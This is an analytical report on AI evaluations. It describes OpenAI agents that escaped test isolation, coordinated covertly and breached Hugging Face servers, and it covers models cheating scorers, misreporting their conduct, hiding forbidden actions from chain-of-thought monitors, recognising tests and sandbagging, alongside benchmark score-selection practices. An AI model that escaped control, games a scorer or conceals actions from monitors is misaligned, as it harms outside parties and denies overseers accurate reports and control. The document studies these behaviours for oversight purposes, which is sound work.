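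The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, or flag, as proof. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI had trained it to persist at difficult work and to collaborate with other agents, and only a small number of employees used it. In July, OpenAI called it a pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, the company said it had never intended to release it. Both statements can be true if "pre-release" only meant "unreleased", but a reader of the first would reasonably have expected the model to go through pre-launch checks.

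OpenAI had also given the agents in the test fewer safeguards than its commercial products have. The agents lacked the classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests), the standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, and the second model that can review risky actions before they happen.

Finally, OpenAI did not run automated monitors on the agents' chains of thought (the working that a model writes out before it acts) in the ExploitGym evaluations, although it already did so in many training runs and in most internal coding use. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* attributes the gap to a misjudgment by OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's technical report adds that earlier monitoring had concentrated on coding rather than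 research work.

Each exemption is easier to defend alone than in combination. A company can reasonably remove safeguards from a model it watches closely, or watch a model less closely when its safeguards are on. OpenAI removed the safeguards and also watched less closely, so it relied heavily on keeping the agents isolated.

OpenAI had several signs that the isolation was failing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the leaders handling the response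 understood how much the agents had been communicating.

By 8 July agents had regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alert about activity on its systems.

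Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely accepts this. Its blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says they "could have". OpenAI also says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

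### What METR could and could not investigate

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

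Many of the agents had tasks that no one could complete in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents could already work out the flags by cheating. But they had read the published description of the test and inferred that the scorer, the program that marks their work, would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI gives more weight than METR to the search for solutions as a motive, but agrees that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to continue after they had the right flag. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include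 the check.

METR's evidence on the agents is good. It examined about 1,300 transcripts, which it believes contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because of the volume, METR delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it says it can't rule out deception in those agents' analysis. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

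The investigation reveals much less about the exemptions. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's response to the incident, and whether the research model would have contributed indirectly to commercial ones. The public therefore knows about the missing monitors and the early warnings mostly from OpenAI. Its admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, but no outsider has published a check of whether they are complete.

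### Testing with safeguards switched off

Some tests need a model without its usual safeguards. If a classifier blocks every request to attack a program, the score shows how well the classifier works and almost nothing about the model. The developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past the classifier or stole the model, both to understand the risk and to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

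This is a reason to remove safeguards that would suppress the ability under test, but not a monitor that reads the transcript and alerts a person, since that can be done without changing the model's answers. It is less clear whether to remove the standing instructions. After the incident, OpenAI found that its commercial harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. An instruction to leave other companies' systems alone shouldn't prevent a model from completing the assigned task, although a developer would have to check that it didn't lower the score.

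When a developer does remove safeguards, it should compensate with protections outside the model. The measures that OpenAI announced are a reasonable start:

- separate layers of isolation, so that one failure doesn't give an agent access to the internet
- monitoring of reasoning and actions during the test, with alerts to staff at any hour
- a pause if responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false
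- clear authority to stop a run and to approve restarting it
- training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely

The rule about pausing may be the most important of these, given that OpenAI's staff correctly identified the test behind an alert on 27 June but let the run continue.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the incident through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. A live alert at that point would have left enough time for someone to stop the run and prevent the break-in.

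However, OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already investigated. It had used what it learned to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so a good result was to be expected. The reported result also omits the system's false alarm rate, which affects whether tired staff will take the next alert seriously. An incident in September is more informative because it was new. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This account also comes from OpenAI, and it shows that isolation had failed again.

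Anthropic has had similar trouble. According to The Next Web, it disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Monitoring takes extra computation, which gives developers a standing reason to exempt some work from it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new system requires roughly 20% additional computation. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, but only if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, it extends the requirement to all tool use.

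The new rule would presumably have covered the model behind the July attack, and it applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release a model. But someone at OpenAI still has to judge how capable a new model is before monitoring becomes mandatory. By Pachocki's account, the company got that judgment wrong last time. A safer rule would require monitoring for every new model that uses tools until tests show it is weak enough to exempt.

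## Choosing, running and scoring the tests

When a developer's rules do cover a model, the developer's staff still have to turn a question such as "could this model break into a well-defended network?" into a score. Their most important choices in doing so fall into six groups.

### Six choices that move a result

| Choice | Tends to raise the score | Tends to lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | a copy tuned for the test, or one with its refusals removed | an early copy, or one that refuses dangerous requests |
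| Elicitation | tailored prompts, extra training, long reasoning | one plain prompt, little reasoning |
| Harness | useful tools and a memory of earlier work | no tools, earlier work deleted |
| Attempts | many, with the best one counted | one, or an average |
| Runs that count | leaving out crashes and timeouts | treating them as failures |
| Scores published | the best variant or setting | an average, or a weaker setting |

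Scoring the answers also involves choices. In October 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models (called LMArena in 2025), changed how it detects AI agents' mistakes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the old rules had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, so Arena switched to an AI judge. A developer can also replace the measure itself, as xAI did for honesty.

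A company benefits from low scores on danger tests and high scores on the mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks it advertises. It might therefore give its model ten attempts at each mathematics problem but only one at each hacking task, and describe both set-ups accurately. An outsider can check for this by comparing the launch announcement with the safety results. If the advertised scores come from a stronger set-up than the danger scores, the danger scores are probably too low.

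OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does reasonably well on this check. It states that its scores are the highest at any level of reasoning effort, and that OpenAI ran two of the main hacking benchmarks without the public product's safeguards.

### Too few attempts

Suppose the imaginary developer Larch gives its model three attempts at a hacking task, and the model's long-run success rate on that task is 30%. The model fails each attempt with probability 0.7, so if the attempts are independent, it fails all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Larch would therefore see no successes about a third of the time, even though the model can do the task quite often.

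In practice Larch doesn't know the true success rate and has to estimate it from the results. Say the model fails ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.741, the tenth root of 0.05

p = 0.259

Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, though this doesn't mean the rate is likely to be that high. If the rate were any higher, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Larch would need 59 straight failures to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

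A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row and looking harmless. Over fifty attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which holds better for repeated attempts at one task than for a mixed set of tasks. In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for it, four attempts would have raised the figure to about 96%. Instead, it kept failing on roughly the same tasks, so more retries would probably have added little. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so retries eliminated nearly all of its failures.

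OpenAI reports scores for both one attempt and four attempts in its text, but its results table includes only the single-attempt scores. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the four-attempt score is usually more relevant.

### Picking the best result

Suppose Larch has ten equally good variants of a model and tests each one once. The scores differ slightly by chance, and Larch publishes the highest.

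Measure each score's random error in standard deviations, the usual unit for the typical size of such errors, and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is below x. The highest of ten errors is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰. Setting this to one half gives Φ(x) = 0.933, and therefore x = 1.50. So half the time, the top score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The average comes from weighting each possible value of the highest error by its probability:

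E = ∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. If the true score is 1,200 points and the standard deviation is 10, Larch will on average publish a score of about 1,215 for a model no better than the other nine. Choosing the lowest score on a danger test makes the result too low by the same amount.

Larch can fix this with little extra work by choosing a variant with one set of results, then testing it again and publishing only the new score. Any luck that raised the variant's first score doesn't carry over to the second. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best also brings an improvement, and the second test will show how much of its lead was real.

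### Private variants and Llama 4

The best-documented case of picking the best comes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking website. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength, so that one of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b).

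Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to find models that companies were testing under false names. They traced 27 of these models to Meta, which was testing them shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for image tasks. They found none from academic labs.

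A company could see the results for all its private variants, release the one that did best and never publish the other scores. Singh and colleagues didn't have the unpublished scores, so they estimated the benefit of this selection in two ways.

The paper simulated variants with an average score of 1,200. Its text gives the gain from testing 20 variants as about 50 points, but a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing only 10. The two figures can't both be right for the same spread of scores, since testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum.

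The other was an experiment on the site itself. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, an AI company, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, so its results could not be used to draw conclusions about the real site. By LMArena's analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and this advantage fades to zero as new votes arrive. The response also argued that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

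LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. A simulation can't establish how large the effect is without a realistic spread of scores, and two copies of one model are far too few to estimate an average gain. LMArena's figure of 11 points is also plausible. The highest score among 50 equally good variants is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above their true score, so a standard deviation of about five points would produce that gain. On the Elo scale, which LMArena uses in its reply, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of contests.

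Calling the gap between identical copies noise doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting noise. An 11-point gain would make almost no difference to a user, but it could easily move a model up a place or two on a leaderboard where four models fit into 17 points. LMArena first replied that it published scores only for models that companies released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, raised a similar objection, that this still let companies test dozens of models and quietly drop the ones that did worse.

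The two sides also disagreed about whether LMArena had favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy. But LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had stated in its March 2024 rules that providers would receive results privately and could withdraw unreleased models. LMArena said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that providers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

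Cohere and LMArena both had an interest in the outcome. LMArena was defending its own product. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, and the paper acknowledges that they had submitted models to the leaderboard and began the study after an unsatisfactory experience with it.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether data from the site helps companies train for it. They trained three copies of a small model on material that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests against a Llama model. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena replied that an AI judge had marked ArenaHard, so the result didn't show a gain with human voters. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows how a model can improve on one kind of test without becoming better in general.

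When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the model on the LMArena leaderboard was not the one the public received. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Meta admitted in fine print that the leaderboard model was an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. Meta's spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants."

Willison (2025) quoted LMArena as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised its Llama 4 model to appeal to voters. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, however, that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The released version did much worse when LMArena tested it, ranking 32nd according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

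Arena has since tightened its rules, which it sets out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that wants a score at launch through Arena's early-release scheme must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if it finds that they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods.

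These rules address the lucky score and the switched model, but not the unpublished results. Companies may still test several variants, and Arena still reports those results privately and lets companies withdraw models. It has not adopted either proposal from Singh and colleagues, who asked it to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time.

### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

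A harness can affect a model's score far more than luck can. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people.

The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep working. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the foundation's semi-private tasks:

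| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%. It said in a footnote that its harness changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes didn't specifically target the benchmark. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness score compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with its developer's own tools. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person.

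OpenAI had argued against the standard approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as much output text. OpenAI called this the fairer test because it trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in its products.

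This is a good argument for reporting the higher score, but it doesn't justify the comparison in OpenAI's results table. The table put Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's preferred settings, beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. Astra's score is about 13 times Sol's in that table, but about 8 times when both models use the standard harness. When both use OpenAI's preferred settings, it is roughly 2.6 times Sol's 38.3%, although Sol's score comes from a different set of games. Astra is a large improvement over Sol in all three comparisons, but OpenAI's table shows the one most favorable to Astra.

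The lead over Claude is even less certain. Strands Agents, which sells its own harness, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. ARC Prize does not appear to have verified this result, and Strands Agents has a reason to promote its product. If the claim is right, most of the gap in OpenAI's table came from the harness.

Some harnesses raise a score without making the model more useful. According to Noqta, a technology blog, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Noqta reports that an earlier Claude model, using a harness tuned to particular games, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. OpenAI's two settings are the kind Chollet accepts.

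Chance may also have affected the scores, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging. For example, on the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This could be partly luck, or the model may have written more of its thinking in its visible notes when it had no hidden reasoning. OpenAI's 99.9% is also the best score from six settings, but the other five scores are so close that picking the best hardly matters.

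For a danger test, the higher score would be the right one to use, because customers can turn on the same features. A setting that makes a model look too good in an advertisement can therefore still measure its risk accurately.

### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI also revised some of Astra's results after publishing them on 3 September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Archived pages document the changes, but the reason for them is disputed. Forlini compared archived copies and found changes to five metrics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's rate of false claims on a hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%.

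OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the particular run. That variation is a reason to publish a range or an average, but it doesn't explain why one run should replace another. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called the practice "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

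The revisions didn't all favour OpenAI. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark rose, and one of the changes doubled Sol's score on a hacking test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI data and evaluation, said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because staff are still settling the model version, harness and grading. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure.

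A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, but the published post gave it as 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists both figures, the first for maximum reasoning effort and the second for high. A likely explanation is that OpenAI switched from reporting the result at the maximum setting to reporting the best result at any setting. A one-line note could have told readers why the score changed.

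### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

A score is also hard to interpret if the developer has seen the questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built FrontierMath from new, unpublished mathematics questions so that the problems couldn't already be in models' training data. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25%. Earlier models had scored under 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only after the announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

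In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to them and most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement, but it still didn't explain who owned the problems or could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the sponsor. Epoch AI conceded that its contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying.

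None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development. That denial covers more than the agreement did, because a company can use a test to choose between versions of a model without training on it. Outsiders couldn't check either assurance. The Decoder quoted Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

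Epoch AI later tested the public version of o3 and got a lower score. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch said that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different selection of problems (180 in one set and 290 in the other). ARC Prize said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before the launch, and that all the released versions were smaller. With so many differences, the gap between the scores can't show whether access to the problems helped.

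Epoch AI's clarification appears to be its latest public statement of the terms. OpenAI owns the 300 commissioned problems and can see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI has promised that in future it will tell contributors and the public about funding and access from the start. OpenAI has also commissioned harder problems, but the clarification doesn't give their access terms in detail.

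The 50 reserved problems are a useful but limited check. If a model scores 25% on them, the 95% uncertainty range is roughly 13% to 37%, so a model that had memorised most of the answers would stand out, but a smaller advantage could easily go undetected. OpenAI also receives the text of these problems and could, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve them. Keeping the text secret too would be safer, but this is difficult when the model runs on its developer's own computers.

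### What a report must state

To judge a score, an outsider needs to know:

- which version of the model the developer tested, whether it is the version users will get and, for a danger test, whether it still refused requests
- the harness, tools, standing instructions, level of reasoning effort and computing budget
- the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
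- the range of uncertainty, including an upper bound when the model never succeeded
- how many variants, settings and runs the developer tried, which ones it left out and why, and whether it set the rule for leaving them out before seeing the results
- who or what marked the answers, and whether the marking rules changed
- who paid for the test, who owns it, and who could see the questions and solutions beforehand
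- whether any competitors' scores in the same table come from the same conditions
- what the developer changed after first publishing the score, with the old figure and the reason

Secrecy doesn't justify leaving out most of this. A developer may need to withhold the questions in a biological weapons test, but disclosing the number of questions or attempts wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Cost is a better reason for running few tests. At the prices in ARC Prize's table, its twelve Astra runs cost about $360,000, and repeating each one ten times would have cost millions. A developer that can afford only one run can still disclose that and give an honest range of uncertainty for the score.

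Much of this reporting is already practical. ARC Prize, a small nonprofit, publishes its test configurations, costs and recordings of individual games, discloses its donors, and promises to explain any reasoning level it leaves out. It also shows why readers should check an evaluator's rules against its results. Its policy caps each run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000, but every Astra run in its table cost more than $17,000. There may be a good reason for the exception, but neither the policy nor the Astra announcement gives one.

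## When the model itself games the test

A developer can disclose every detail of a test and still publish a misleading score, because the model's behaviour can distort the result. Suppose Larch asks its model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string. The model finds the string in a file that Larch forgot to protect and submits it without attacking the network. Larch's results show a success because the string is correct. This is called exploiting the scorer, or cheating, and it usually makes a model look more capable than it is.

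Larch also tests whether its model will hide a mistake from a customer. If the model recognises the scenario as a test, it may confess every time and then behave differently with real customers. Its perfect score would look the same as an honest model's. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, because the model may decide that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

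Sandbagging is hard to spot from a model's score, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model held back or didn't know. Sandbagging often depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. But if the instructions say that a high score will lead to restrictions, the model has a reason to underperform without having to detect the test.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task Sol used its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

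METR therefore had to decide how to score the runs in which Sol cheated, and it calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon even when the model does the same things. Suppose Larch's model makes 20 attempts at ten-hour tasks. It solves six properly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if Larch discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below ten hours, exactly ten hours or above ten hours, respectively.

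METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is what the model achieves within the rules. But this can understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. On a hacking test, however, breaking into the scorer may itself demonstrate the dangerous skill.

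Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the range extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Even the number of cheating runs depends on a judgement about what the task allowed, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A company free to choose the rule after seeing the results could pick whichever figure suited it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. A figure above 270 hours would have looked like a very large advance.

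METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was probably the best judgement available, but it was less independent than one based on METR's own measurements would have been.

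OpenAI accepts that the cheating happened. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises METR's findings and suggests that the behaviour may come from better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent.

### Cheating in hacking tests

Other models besides Sol cheat too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and published the results in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat, but all of them sometimes tried.

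The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 out of 475), Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear relationship between these rates and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those scores.

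Small differences between models mean little, because with 475 runs, chance alone could move a rate of 14.1% by about three percentage points in either direction. OpenAI's system card also reports different figures from AISI, 12% for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. By those figures Sol, the newer model, cheats less often than GPT-5.5, but by AISI's July figures it cheats slightly more often. AISI revised its monitor several times, which might account for the change, but neither document explains it.

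In the most serious case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model, which OpenAI's system card identifies as Sol, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. Impossible tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

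Asking the models about their conduct did not work well. They did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but presented it as allowed.

The models' chains of thought also didn't reliably reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cheating cases. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, because it adjusts how much it writes at each step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Neither AISI's post nor The Decoder's article includes a response from Anthropic.

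### Recognising the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported the best-known measurement of evaluation awareness. They studied an experimental model from the stage of o3's training when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, before its safety training began. During this stage, the share of answers in alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

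In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post written with Apollo, OpenAI reported that the rise occurred even though this stage of training included no alignment exercises. On capability tests, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test, but it reasoned more about how it would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Newer models have shown a similar rise in metagaming during training.

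The 20.6% figure counts only what the model wrote down, so it can't show how often the model recognised a test without saying so. This makes recent results hard to interpret. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo found written awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may recognise tests less often or only mention them less often.

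Li and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models directly. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. In random pairs of one test transcript and one real one, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures what a model can recognise when asked, which is probably more than it notices unprompted. The results also depend on the transcripts used. For example, the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings.

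A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments that edit the model's reasoning. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes two that Apollo ran with OpenAI. The model took more covert actions against its instructions when the researchers removed passages about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such passages. The effect was clear but partial. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues which found that the awareness models put into words had only a limited effect on their behaviour. The effect probably varies by model and test, so evaluators have to measure it each time.

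*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

One promising response is to test with material from real use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and checks the new replies for bad behaviour. It reports almost no metagaming in these tests. The method is harder to apply to agents, because OpenAI has to simulate their tools. When it asked Sol to pick out the real record from a pair, Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Past conversations also can't include requests that nobody has made yet, which may matter most for a new ability.

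### Looking for sandbagging

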